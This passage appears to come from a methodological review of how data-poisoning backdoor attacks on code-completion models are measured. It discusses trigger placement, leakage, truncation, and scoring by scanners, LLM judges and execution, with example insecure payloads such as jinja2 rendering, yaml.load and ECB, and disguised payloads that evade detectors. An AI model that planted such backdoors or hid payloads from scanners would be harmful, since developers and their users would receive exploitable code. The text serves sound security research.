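Schuster and colleagues had much less of this problem. They trained their GPT-2-based model on their own code collection, reusing only the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens) from a model trained on ordinary text. They trained their other model, Pythia, on the same repositories. Neither model had an earlier round of training on code that could have included the test repositories, although copies of test files could still have been in the training set. Few researchers could do the same with a current model, because training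 one from scratch is too expensive.

A model that remembers the original files from pre-training should be more likely to produce the safe call they contain, which makes attacks look weaker. When researchers compare several attacks on the same model and prompts, the effect is similar for each, so the ranking should stay largely the same. Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret, because the larger model may remember more of the originals. SIMPLE's average success rate within ten attempts fell from 41.9% on the CodeGen model with 350 million parameters to 35.4% on the one with 2.7 billion. Better memory of the safe originals could explain that drop, but it cannot explain the path-traversal results of Rubel and colleagues. Their attack with the Apache licence as its trigger produced the payload in 66% of completions on their smallest model, 37% on the middle one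 and 67% on the largest.

Leakage of this kind is common in research on language models and security. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences, published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper. They found leakage throughout 15 papers and in part of the work in another five, and judged it likely in 27 more. These 47 papers are 65% of the total, although a later passage in *Chasing Shadows* gives 57%. Only ten of the 47 discussed the problem.

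The "likely" group includes papers that tested a model on data that was public before the model's training ended. Prompts cut from old GitHub files fit that description. The survey covered the conference where TrojanPuzzle appeared, but Evertz and colleagues deliberately do not say which papers have which problem.

They also measured how much leakage raises a model's score. They trained the code model CodeT5+ to recognise vulnerable functions, using three standard datasets, and then added growing portions of the test set to the training data. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vulnerabilities a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Adding a fifth of the test set raised F1 by between 0.08 and 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

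The experiment shows that a modest overlap can shift a result noticeably, but in attack tests, leaked originals would lower the measured success rate. Leakage raises the score in vulnerability detection because the leaked answer is the correct one, whereas in a poisoning test the leaked answer is the safe call, which counts as a failure of the attack.

Other evidence suggests that models do not always memorise public code. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions from well-known C and C++ projects and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the functions, even approximately. They did no better with 100 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe their changes. The researchers conclude that the models had probably not trained on this material.

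Reciting half a function is a demanding test, however. A model needs to remember far less to prefer `render_template` at one particular place. A probe for cut files could check whether the model reproduces details that are hard to guess. An unpoisoned model could complete `recipes.py` with a template called `search.html` without having seen the file, because the function is called `search`. If the original template had an odd name like `srch_v2_old.html` and the model produced it, the model would almost certainly have seen the file. It is safer to test on code published after the model's training ended, as Evertz and colleagues recommend where possible.

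### Files chosen because somebody wrote safe code

Even prompts the model has never seen may be unrepresentative, because selecting files that contain the safe call leaves out files whose programmers used the insecure call or solved the problem another way.

Leaving out the insecure cases matters much more for some payloads than for others, according to counts from Aghakhani and colleagues. It changes almost nothing for the `jinja2` payload, which was very rare in their collection. For path traversal, `send_file` occurred 504 times in the whole collection, which suggests roughly 200 occurrences in the part they searched for test files. In that part, 88 files contained the safe call. The comparison is crude, since a file can contain several calls and `send_file` is harmless when the visitor can't influence the file name. Even so, the 88 files may be a minority of the places where a Flask programmer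 sends a file to a visitor.

Both poisoned and unpoisoned models would probably write `send_file` more often on the missing files than on the tested ones, because the missing files come from programmers who use that function. The success rate among all developers could therefore be higher than the tests suggest, while the part of it due to the attack could be smaller.

Choosing files by their safe call also makes TrojanPuzzle look more effective, because the attack needs part of its payload to appear in the prompt. Aghakhani and colleagues report that 98% of the files with `render_template()` also have an import line containing the word `render`, as expected of files that call the function. But a new file may have no such line if the programmer has not yet decided how to render the page. The 98% figure covers finished files that use the safe function, and the share of unfinished files in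 which the attack could work may be much lower.

Some tests instead select files by the security-relevant choice the programmer faced. For SQL injection, Aghakhani and colleagues collected 249 files with database queries that took at least one parameter, however the query was written, so the pool can include queries that were already unsafe. Schuster and colleagues searched for any line that chose an encryption mode or SSL version, which also admits lines where the programmer picked a bad option. Both approaches come closer to the range of code that developers write.

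The "secure counterpart" is secure only with respect to the one choice under test, so a file that uses it was not necessarily written by a careful programmer. Two of the three projects in Schuster and colleagues' case studies encrypt data in CBC mode, the better choice in their test. An anonymous reviewer noticed that one of these projects uses a fixed starting value that should change with every message, and that the other does not check encrypted messages before decrypting them, which may let an attacker recover part of their contents.

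Tran and colleagues use a broader check for their tests on real code, keeping only scripts in which the code scanner CodeQL finds no vulnerability of the relevant kind. One set consists of 1,000 random scripts, and four others contain scripts that use functions connected with particular weaknesses, such as `os.path.join()` for path traversal or `subprocess.run()` for command injection. The check does not require one specific safe call, so it admits more ways of writing the program, but it also admits scripts with vulnerabilities that CodeQL misses.

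The opposite approach is to cut a file just before vulnerable code. This covers the careless programmers whom the usual selection leaves out, but the results are harder to interpret. The model may write the insecure call because it was poisoned, because it is continuing a careless author's style, or because it memorized the original file. Memorization therefore raises the measured success rate here, instead of lowering it as it does under the usual selection. Attributing the result to the attack requires running an unpoisoned model on the same prompts.

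Tran and colleagues made their training samples from scripts that a language model had written for the purpose. They removed the function in which CodeQL had found the vulnerability and used the rest of the script as the prompt. They made sure the vulnerability lay only in the removed part, because otherwise the model could have copied the insecure pattern from the prompt. They also set aside 800 samples per weakness for testing. Because these samples are synthetic, the separate tests on real scripts are needed to show how well the attack works on code written by real programmers.

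## How does the text left before the cut change the result?

Cutting a file removes the safe call but leaves other traces of it. In `recipes.py`, from the invented recipe website, line 2 still imports `render_template`. Programmers rarely import a function they don't use, so the import makes `render_template(` a likely continuation. The file doesn't import `jinja2`, which the payload needs. The prompt therefore favours the safe call even before the model reaches the function it has to complete.

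How much an import reveals about the original call depends on the payload. A file that imports `send_from_directory` by name often doesn't import `send_file`, so path-traversal prompts favour the safe call. But `import yaml` doesn't show whether the programmer called `yaml.safe_load()` or `yaml.load()`, and importing `AES` doesn't show which encryption mode they used.

An attack can succeed even when an import before the cut points to the original function. Most files that call `send_from_directory()` import it by name, yet the small model that Rubel and colleagues poisoned wrote `send_file` in 64% of completions. The import is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the same attack produced the `jinja2` payload in only 1%. The researchers attribute that failure to the payload, which is rare code for a common task.

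### An import that one attack needs

For TrojanPuzzle, the same import also helps the attack, because it supplies the missing part of the payload. About 98% of the relevant files for the `jinja2` payload have such an import. The share is 91.88% for unsafe deserialization and 87.5% for path traversal. For SQL injection, the missing part is a pair of single quotation marks, which Aghakhani and colleagues found in only 93 of 249 files (37.35%).

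These shares roughly limit how often TrojanPuzzle can succeed. If the test files are typical, about five of the 40 path-traversal prompts lack the import. The best rates within ten attempts on this weakness were 80% for SIMPLE and 55% for TrojanPuzzle. If TrojanPuzzle had matched SIMPLE's 80% on prompts with the import and failed on the rest, its rate would have been 0.875 × 80% = 70%. Missing imports could therefore explain about 10 of the 25 percentage points between the two attacks, or less if `send` also appears elsewhere in the files without the import.

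Researchers can test the import's influence by deleting the safe function's name from it. Line 2 of `recipes.py` would become `from flask import Flask, request`. If the import was lowering SIMPLE's rate, that rate should rise. TrojanPuzzle's rate could move either way, because the edit removes both a cue for the safe call and part of the payload. Researchers should also run an unpoisoned model on the edited prompts, since its rate may change too. The edit works best when the cut falls at the first safe call in the file, because after a later cut the prompt would still contain a call to a function that the file no longer imports.

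### The first call and the second

Cutting `recipes.py` at its first or its second call to `render_template` gives two different tests. After a cut at the first call, the import is the model's only evidence of how this website renders its pages. After a cut at the second, the prompt also contains a worked example:

```python
@app.route("/")
def index():
    recipes = storage.latest(10)
    return render_template("index.html", recipes=recipes)

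@app.route("/search")
def search():
    """Show the recipes that match the visitor's query."""
    query = request.args.get("q", "")
    results = storage.find(query)
    return
```

The second cut should give a lower success rate, because the model can write the payload there only by departing from a pattern that appears seven lines earlier.

The payload would also do more obvious harm at the cut in `search()`. That function puts the visitor's own query into the page, so an attacker only has to send someone a prepared link. `index()` shows recipes from the site's storage, so an attacker would first have to get a script into one of them. A researcher who always cuts at the first call avoids the worked example but may test the less dangerous of the two places.

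Schuster and colleagues scored only the first choice in a file because models tend to repeat an earlier choice. In their example, repetition is correct, because a program has to decrypt a message in the same mode it used to encrypt it. `search()` doesn't have to render its page in the same way as `index()`, so the tendency to repeat may be weaker there. Repetition also helps the attacker. If a developer accepts ECB at the first choice, the model will probably suggest ECB at the second, even if the attack alone would have had little effect there.

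Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured how strongly existing code influences new code when nobody has poisoned the model. They studied coding agents, which explore a repository and edit its files themselves. For 20 tasks in five C and C++ projects, they removed the code at the site of a known memory-safety bug and had an agent write it again. Each task had two versions, which differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the repository was. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure.

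The effect was much smaller when the existing code had less to do with the task. In a second experiment, agents wrote 96 new web applications in repositories that already held independent applications. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications. Existing applications whose weaknesses could not occur in the new application made little difference.

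Line 10 of `recipes.py` is the same call, a few lines earlier in the same file, so it resembles the C and C++ experiment more than the web one. The size of the effect may differ for a model that only continues a file, but Sun and colleagues cite evidence that the effect also occurs in plain completion. Pearce and co-workers changed the security of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, by placing secure or vulnerable example functions in the prompt.

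Comments can have a similar effect. A docstring such as "Render search.html with autoescaping" would almost name the safe call. According to earlier work that Sun and colleagues review, even faulty code inside comments can lead models to repeat the fault, and instructions to ignore it help only partly. Searching the text above the cut for the safe function's name finds the most obvious of these clues but misses those that describe the function without naming it.

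The simplest way to check whether earlier calls affect the result is to cut the same file at both places and report the two rates separately. Researchers could also follow Sun and colleagues' design by keeping the second cut and changing only line 10, once to the safe version and once to the payload. The difference between the rates for these two versions would show how much of the result comes from imitation.

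### Clues in ordinary code

The code around a choice can reveal what the programmer chose, even without an import or an earlier call. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied deprecated functions, which remain in a library although its makers advise against using them. They collected 9,022 Python functions that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called its replacement. They cut each one just before the line with the first such call and had seven models, including three sizes of CodeGen, continue the code.

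The models mostly used the same version as the original author. When they wrote one of the two versions, they used the deprecated one roughly 70–90% of the time in functions whose authors had used it, and 9–18% of the time in functions whose authors had used the replacement.

The prompts contained only lines from the function itself, so imports at the top of the file cannot explain the gap. One function first checks that the user has at least version 1.9.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. That version deprecated the old call, so a model that has learned PyTorch's history could infer the right answer. Memorization may also have contributed, because the models could have seen some of these functions in training.

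Poisoning tests normally use only files that originally contained the safe call. If the code around a safe call tends to differ from the code around an unsafe one, these prompts make the model more likely to write the safe call, even after a researcher has deleted every import and comment that mentions it. The only way to correct this is to add test files that originally contained the unsafe call.

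### How much of the line the cut removes

A completion contains the payload only if two things happen. The model first has to arrive at the security-relevant choice, for example by rendering a page at this point and not returning plain text. It then has to take the insecure option. For a single prompt,

P(payload) = P(choice) × P(insecure | choice)

where the last term is the probability of the insecure version among completions that make the choice at all. Suppose a poisoned model renders a page in 40% of its completions and uses the payload in half of those. Its success rate is 40% × 50% = 20%. If the prompt goes a little further and already commits the model to the choice, the first factor becomes 100% and the rate rises to 50%. The model and the poison are the same in both tests.

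Subtracting an unpoisoned model's rate does not remove the difference between the two cuts. Suppose the unpoisoned model makes the choice as often as the poisoned one, and takes the insecure option in 5% of those cases. Its overall rate of insecure completions is then 2% with the first cut and 5% with the second, so the apparent effect of the poisoning is 18 percentage points with the first and 45 with the second.

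The line that sets up encryption shows how the first factor grows as the cut moves to the right:

| The prompt ends with | What the model still has to decide |
|---|---|
| The line above | Whether to encrypt anything here, with which algorithm, and in which mode |
| `cipher = AES.` | Whether to create a cipher, and in which mode |
| `cipher = AES.new(` | The arguments, including the mode |
| `cipher = AES.new(key, AES.` | Which attribute of the module comes next, normally the mode |

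Deeper cuts work only for payloads whose safe and insecure versions begin with the same text. A prompt that ends in `render_template(` rules out the `jinja2` payload, so even a perfectly poisoned model would score close to zero on it. For unsafe deserialization, the cut can go as far as `yaml.`, since both versions start with it.

Two cutting scripts that fit the same one-sentence description could produce very different attack success rates. Aghakhani and colleagues remove the safe call and everything after it. In the line `data = yaml.safe_load(f)`, the call starts at `yaml`, so the prompt should end in `data =`. A script that searches only for `safe_load` would leave `data = yaml.`, and the model would then have little to do but load the file, either safely or unsafely.

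### Reading rates from different depths

Some of Rubel and colleagues' rates are hard to compare, because they removed the whole line for most weaknesses but cut after the opening parenthesis for encryption and password hashing. On their smallest model, the directional-map attack produced the payload in 64% of completions for path traversal and 57% for encryption. The path-traversal test was harder because the model also had to decide to send a file. If it did so in 80% of its completions, it chose the insecure function in 64 / 80 = 80% of those. In the encryption test, the prompt already included the start of the call, so the model had practically no such decision to make, and 57% is close to the rate at which it chose the insecure option when it had a choice.

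The same problem is clearer when rates are low. The attack scored 1% both for the `jinja2` payload and for password hashing. The hashing prompt ends with `hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac(`, so the model had to supply a number of rounds in nearly every completion, and the attack evidently failed to make it choose a low one. The `jinja2` result is ambiguous because the model may have used the safe function nearly every time, or it may often have written something unrelated to templates. If it often wrote something unrelated, cutting the prompt later might have revealed a stronger attack.

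Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two factors separately. They give the share of completions that contain either version of the function, then the share of those that contain the deprecated one. Researchers studying poisoning could do the same by sorting their existing completions into those with the payload, those with the safe call and those with neither.

The only reliable way to learn the attack success rate at another depth is to run the test there. For a set of prompts, a rate calculated from the results of a shallower cut can be far off, as an example with two prompts shows. On the first, the model makes the choice in 80% of completions and takes the insecure option in a quarter of those, for a success rate of 20%. On the second, it never makes the choice, but it would take the insecure option 75% of the time if the prompt forced it to choose. The average success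 rate is 10%, and the average share of completions that make the choice is 40%. Dividing 10% by 40% gives 25%, but forcing the choice on both prompts would give an average success rate of 50%. The extra text in a deeper prompt may also change the odds between the two options.

Schuster and colleagues' tests are an extreme case, because their models could choose only from the attributes of one module. For encryption, this practically forces the model to choose an encryption mode. In their first case study, the unpoisoned model gave 98.9% of its probability to four encryption modes and 0.7% to `block_size`, which is not a mode.

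For the SSL version, the same restriction leaves much more open. One case study used Remi, a library for building web interfaces, at a line that sets the protocol version. The unpoisoned model's five favourite attributes were:

| Attribute | Probability before the attack | A protocol version? |
|---|---|---|
| `CERT_REQUIRED` | 35.9% | No |
| `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` | 28.0% | Yes |
| `CERT_NONE` | 24.6% | No |
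| `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` | 6.0% | Yes, the insecure payload |
| `SSLContext` | 3.1% | No |

The two protocol versions in the list add up to 34%, and SSLv3 accounts for 6 / 34 = 18% of that. (The 2.4% of the probability outside the top five could change these figures slightly.) After the attack on this repository, SSLv3 had 98.2% and `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` had 1.8%. The attack raised the probability that the model names a protocol version from about 34% to 100%, and the insecure SSLv3's share of that probability from about 18% to 98%. The published increase from 6.0% to 98.2% combines both changes.

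### What falls out of the context window

Software that keeps the text nearest the cursor drops the top of a prompt that exceeds the context window, so a long file may be cut a second time unintentionally. CodeGen's context window is 2,048 tokens, so at ten tokens a line this begins after about 200 lines. If the software reserves 128 tokens for the completion, 1,920 remain for the prompt. Imports and licence notices are usually at the top of a file, so they are dropped first.

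The loss affects the attacks differently. The prompt may no longer contain the part of the payload that TrojanPuzzle needs, which lowers its success rate. SIMPLE and COVERT do not need the import, and without it their prompts have one less pointer to the safe call, so their rates may go up. An attack that relies on a licence line loses its trigger. On a set with many long files, the window could change the ranking of the attacks.

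Rubel and colleagues allow at most 150 lines between the trigger and the cut, but the trigger can still fall outside the 1,920-token limit if those lines average 13 or more tokens each. They expect larger context windows to solve this problem in time.

Until a model's window is large enough, this placement makes the attack look stronger than it would be on files with the notice at the top. In the path-traversal test, the small model wrote the payload in 64% of completions with the trigger and 7% without it. If 30% of real prompts were too long for the notice to stay in view, the rate would fall to

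0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 7% = 47%

The 30% is an assumption. Measuring the share for a given test set only requires counting the tokens between the top of each file and the cut.

In their tests of attacks on a single repository, Schuster and colleagues inserted the security choice at a random place in each file, often far from the trigger, the text identifying the repository, which was often at the top. Their GPT-2-based model chose ECB first in 73.6% of these tests, compared with 100% when the attack was aimed at all files. GPT-2 normally has a window of 1,024 tokens, so some prompts may have lost the identifying text. If the attack always worked when that text was in the window and never otherwise, losing it in 26.4% of the prompts would explain the whole gap. Other causes are just as possible, because an attack on one repository also has to teach the model when not to suggest ECB. Sorting the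 results by the distance between the identifying text and the choice would help distinguish these explanations.

To test an attack on one developer, Aghakhani and colleagues added an author line, which also belongs at the beginning of the file. After one round of fine-tuning, this attack did about as well on prompts with the line as the untargeted attack had done on the original prompts. Either few prompts were long enough to lose the line, or the model wrote the payload whether or not it saw the line; the result could mean either. Running the same poisoned models on prompts without the line would have shown which explanation was right.

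### How common truncation is

Evertz and colleagues counted how often code exceeds common window sizes in research on vulnerability detection. They measured the functions labelled as vulnerable in the three datasets that they also used to study leakage:

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
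| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
| All three, pooled | 37,409 | 50.5% | 29.6% | 13.6% |

The last row adds up their counts. Their own averages differ slightly between the text and the table (49.3% and 52.8% for the smallest window). Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in their survey used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or less. Such a model cannot find CVE-2014-2669, for instance, because the line that causes the bug lies outside the window. Truncation affected or probably affected 24 of the 72 papers in the survey, and ten of those 24 discussed it.

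The percentages do not apply directly to completion prompts. They come from C and C++ functions, and functions with vulnerabilities may be longer than most. But a completion prompt contains everything in the file above the cut, often many functions, so it could exceed the window more often. Truncation may also remove the bug a detector is supposed to find, whereas in a completion prompt it removes the code farthest from the cursor and keeps the code next to it.

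Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the size of the window and how often their inputs exceed it. For poisoning tests, it would also help to report separate success rates for prompts that fit and prompts that don't. A difference between the two groups could also come from earlier calls, which tend to be more numerous in long prompts. A cleaner test is to take the prompts that lost their imports, put the import lines back at the start of the text the model receives, and drop an equal number of tokens from the code just below them. If the success rate changes, the missing imports are very likely the reason.

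Researchers should also check which end of a long prompt their software removes. Some widely used libraries remove the end by default. The model then continues the file from somewhere in the middle, far from where the safe call was, and the test counts the missing payload as a failed attack.

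## What counts as reproducing the insecure completion?

To count successes, researchers need a rule for deciding which completions are hits. The rule is easy to apply when a model writes exactly the payload or exactly the safe call, but many completions do neither. Suppose a poisoned model has to continue the invented `recipes.py` after the word `return` in `search()`. It could write any of these:

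| Completion | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `jinja2.Template(open("templates/search.html").read()).render(query=query, results=results)` | Payload |
| `"<h1>Results for " + query + "</h1>"` | Another weakness |
| `render_template("search.html", query=query, results=results)` | Secure counterpart |
| `{"count": len(results)}` | Unrelated code |
| `jinja2.Template(open("templates/search.html").read())` | Broken fragment |

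The second completion puts the visitor's query into the page unprotected. It is as dangerous as the payload, but it isn't the code that the poison trains the model to write. The last completion starts like the payload, so the poison probably had an effect, but the final `.render()` is missing. Flask can't send a template object to a browser, so the visitor would only get an error page.

A completion can also contain both the safe call and the payload. At ten tokens a line, 128 tokens cover about a dozen lines, so the model may finish `search()` with the safe call and then write the payload in another page function. A rule that accepts the payload anywhere in the completion counts this as a hit. Researchers have to score only the first security choice after the cut to measure what happens there.

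A completion without the payload may still be bad code, so subtracting the attack success rate from 100% does not give the share of secure completions. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found examples of this problem when they tested methods for making models write safer code in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. In 63 cases, one method, PromSec, turned a model's working but insecure code into code that passed the security check but no longer worked. In 92% of those cases, it had simply removed the vulnerable part.

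### Searching for the payload's text

The simplest rule is a text search. It is fast and works even on code that doesn't run, but its errors depend on the exact search string. The `yaml` payload is a good example because `yaml.load()` is dangerous with one loader and harmless with another:

| Completion | Dangerous with an untrusted file? | Search for `yaml.load(` | Search for `Loader=yaml.Loader` |
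|---|---|---|---|
| `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)` | No | False hit | No hit |
| `# Avoid yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | No | False hit | False hit |
| `yaml.load(f, yaml.Loader)` | Yes | Hit | Miss |
| `yaml.unsafe_load(f)` | Yes | Miss | Miss |

A model writing the payload in a comment is a realistic problem. COVERT hides its payload in docstrings, so Aghakhani and colleagues had to design the attack to keep the model from learning to write the payload only in docstrings. A text search can't show whether they succeeded, because it matches the payload in docstrings as well as in code.

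Parsing the code solves this problem, because Python's parser discards comments and treats a docstring as a piece of text. The following check looks for the payload only among real function calls. It ignores calls above the cut, which the model didn't write:

```python
import ast

def is_payload(call):
    return (ast.unparse(call.func) == "yaml.load"
            and any(k.arg == "Loader"
                    and ast.unparse(k.value) == "yaml.Loader"
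                    for k in call.keywords))

tree = ast.parse(prompt + completion)
hit = any(isinstance(node, ast.Call)
          and node.lineno >= cut_line
          and is_payload(node)
          for node in ast.walk(tree))
```

The check gives the right answer for the first three rows of the table but misses the last two. It also fails on a file with an unfinished last line, which is common when completions stop at a fixed length, so researchers have to remove the incomplete statement before running the check.

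### Using a security scanner

Scanners automate this kind of check for many weaknesses. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Bandit inspects a Python program's syntax tree, while Semgrep applies rules that follow the source code's syntax. CodeQL can also trace data from one function to another. Such tracing matters for `send_file`, which is dangerous only if the visitor can influence the file name. The line that sets the name is often above the cut, so the scanner needs the prompt and the completion together.

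Tran and colleagues use CodeQL in this way. A scanner suits their attack because they trained the model on thousands of different vulnerable scripts per weakness, so there is no single payload to search for. But they also used CodeQL to determine which of those training scripts were vulnerable. The model may have learned to write the kinds of vulnerability that CodeQL detects, so CodeQL may find a larger share of the vulnerabilities in its output than it would in other code.

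Scanners often give different results on the same code. Dai and colleagues ran CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer on one model's answers to 1,140 programming tasks. CodeQL rated 98.8% of the answers secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

To find out which tools were right, they checked a small sample from another model by hand. They report 44 cases, but their results add up to 42, half of them vulnerable:

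| Tool | Vulnerable samples found, of 21 | Secure samples wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

A scanner can also get the overall share of secure programs nearly right while misjudging many individual ones. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two scanners with human judgments of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The human reviewers rated 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure but agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of the programs. CodeQL rated 80% secure and agreed with the reviewers on 61%.

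Errors like these can distort an attack success rate. If p is the true share of vulnerable completions, s the share of vulnerable code that a scanner finds, and f the share of secure code that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep 54%. Their other figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure programs and Semgrep about 32%. (The same figures imply agreement rates of 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep, which don't quite match the published ones.) With these error rates, the two scanners would give the following results:

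| True share of vulnerable completions | Measured with CodeQL | Measured with Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 60% | 25% | 45% |

These error rates are averages over many weaknesses, and a scanner can do much better or worse on a particular payload. Scanners also differ in which weaknesses they cover. When *PurpCode* (2025) compared two scanners on code written by language models, Amazon's CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list of the most dangerous, and CodeQL reported four. But Semgrep has a public rule for the `jinja2` payload, and Aghakhani and colleagues used it to find every poison file that SIMPLE had produced. A scanner with that rule would be a good way to count SIMPLE's hits.

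It would be a poor way to count CodeBreaker's, because the better the disguise worked, the more hits the scanner would overlook.

### Using a language model as the judge

The two language models in Dai and colleagues' test had the opposite problem from CodeQL. They found nearly all the vulnerable samples because they flagged nearly everything, and Llama would have flagged any sample. In one case, Qwen flagged a program because it could leak sensitive information through its log, although the program kept no log.

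Yan and colleagues saw similar errors from GPT-4. They gave it 40 harmless snippets, 20 for each of two common Python features, and it flagged all 20 for one feature and 13 for the other.

All of these models are at least two years old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Asking "Is this code vulnerable?" can also lead a model to look for any conceivable problem, so a narrower question, such as "Does the new code render this page through `jinja2` directly?", should be easier to answer correctly. Researchers can estimate the remaining error by having people label a few hundred completions and comparing the judge's answers with those labels.

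### What "154 → 0" means

Yan and colleagues made detection part of the score. For the `jinja2` payload with the added comment, they report SIMPLE's result after one round of fine-tuning as "154 → 0". The model wrote 154 insecure suggestions in 400 completions, and none remained after the researchers removed those that a scanner or GPT-4 could detect. All of SIMPLE's hits contain the same recognisable payload, so a tool that detects one detects all of them. CodeBreaker's numbers do not change, because these tools do not detect its payloads.

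The adjusted count reverses the ranking of some attacks. In the same test, the most heavily disguised version of CodeBreaker produced 118 insecure suggestions, or 29.5% of completions, compared with 38.5% for SIMPLE. A developer who doesn't scan suggestions would therefore see SIMPLE's payload more often. If the developer scans everything with the right tools and heeds every warning, SIMPLE's rate drops to zero while CodeBreaker's stays at 29.5%.

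The number before the arrow measures what the model learned, while the number after it also depends on the victim's tools. If a scanner gained a rule for CodeBreaker's payload, the number after the arrow could fall to zero without any change in the model. The number before the arrow is the one comparable with the rates from TrojanPuzzle or from Rubel and colleagues, since neither study removes detectable suggestions.

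### Reading the completions

People can recognise an unusual form of the payload and ignore a payload in a comment, but reading completions takes time. Yan and colleagues checked 10,800 completions by hand, 400 for each combination of three CodeBreaker versions, three rounds of fine-tuning and three temperatures. At 30 seconds each, that would take 90 hours.

They wanted to know whether the insecure code actually worked, and did not count it as a hit if it didn't. They sorted the failures into four kinds:

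| | Lightest disguise | Medium disguise | Heaviest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part before the end is missing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The end is missing | 3 | 2 | 44 |
| Right structure, but wrong names or keywords | 24 | 17 | 34 |
| Words from the payload appear in unrelated code | 9 | 2 | 77 |
| **All completions related to the payload** | **1,291** | **1,368** | **1,007** |
| **Share that works** | **97.2%** | **98.2%** | **84.6%** |

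In one example of the last kind of failure, the model used a variable name from the payload for the text of an error message. A search for that name would have counted this as a hit. The shares of working code were similar (96.1%, 92.9% and 88.6%) for a second payload, which turns off the check that a web server is genuine.

Only 3,666 of the 10,800 completions were related to the payload. A broad text search could have selected most of these for reading and saved about two thirds of the work.

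The manual check covers only CodeBreaker's three versions. If completions from SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle did not go through a similar check, their counts may include some broken payloads and be slightly too high in comparison.

Human readers make mistakes too, so it helps to have two people judge the same code independently. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, one reviewer read all 1,080 programs and a second read 108 of them. Their agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their task was fairly narrow, however, because they only had to look for one known weakness in each program.

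### Payloads that run out of room

The 128-token limit caused many of the 44 missing ends among payloads with the heaviest disguise. Yan and colleagues expect that a higher limit would reduce such failures, but cut-off payloads seem to explain only a small part of the difference between the versions. The lightest disguise produced 1,255 working payloads and the heaviest 852, a gap of 403. If all 44 payloads with missing ends had been complete and correct, the gap would still have been 359.

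The limit's full effect could be larger. If a model writes ten lines of other code before the payload, the completion may end before any recognisable part of the payload appears, and the manual check would not have classed it as related. Researchers can estimate this effect by recording how many completions reach the limit and letting a sample of them continue. A longer limit also gives the model more opportunities to write the payload elsewhere in the file, so the additional hits should count only if they belong to the function at the cut.

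### Running the code

An execution test checks what the completed program does. For `recipes.py`, it could start the website, search for a word in angle brackets and inspect the page. The safe version turns the brackets into `&lt;` and `&gt;`, while the payload leaves them unchanged. Disguising the payload doesn't affect the result, since the code still does the same thing. But the hand-built heading from the first table would also fail this test, so a failure doesn't show whether the model wrote the payload or another weakness.

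The test also needs a program that runs, and a cut file usually won't run on its own. Someone has to restore the code that followed the cut and supply the project's other modules, such as `storage`. Even then, the payload would crash in `recipes.py` because the file never imports `jinja2`, so the completion would fail under a strict execution test. A developer would probably add the missing import within seconds, perhaps at the editor's suggestion, and then have a working vulnerability. Researchers could add missing imports automatically before they run the code.

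In *SecRepoBench*, Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025) tested code completions by running them in 27 real C and C++ projects. The study did not involve poisoning. They removed code at 318 places where developers had fixed a security bug, then asked models to fill the gaps. After compiling the whole project, they ran the developers' unit tests to check whether the new code worked, and ran an input known to crash the old, vulnerable version to check whether the bug was back.

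The best combination tested was OpenAI's o3 model in the agent framework OpenHands. It passed the unit tests on 76.4% of the tasks and the security test on 67.9%, but passed both on only 53.5%. So on 22.9% of the tasks, the code worked but was vulnerable. A poisoner would want this kind of completion because the developer sees nothing wrong. On another 14.4%, the code passed the security test but not the unit tests. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) gives another reason to measure correctness and security separately. In its executable benchmark, context meant to help models write working code improved correctness more than security.

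Execution tests also produce false hits and misses. Shen and colleagues assume that an input that exposed the old bug will also expose a bug in newly written code. If the new code fails only on some other input, the test misses the vulnerability. If it crashes for an unrelated reason, the test can report the old vulnerability by mistake. Code that doesn't compile can't crash, so it needs a separate category. Compilation errors ended 8.5% of tasks when the OpenHands agent framework ran with o3, and 21% when the Aider framework ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

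Many payloads in poisoning tests, such as ECB encryption, run without crashing. To detect ECB, a test has to encrypt two identical blocks and check whether the results match. For password hashing, the test can replace the hashing function with one that records the number of rounds.

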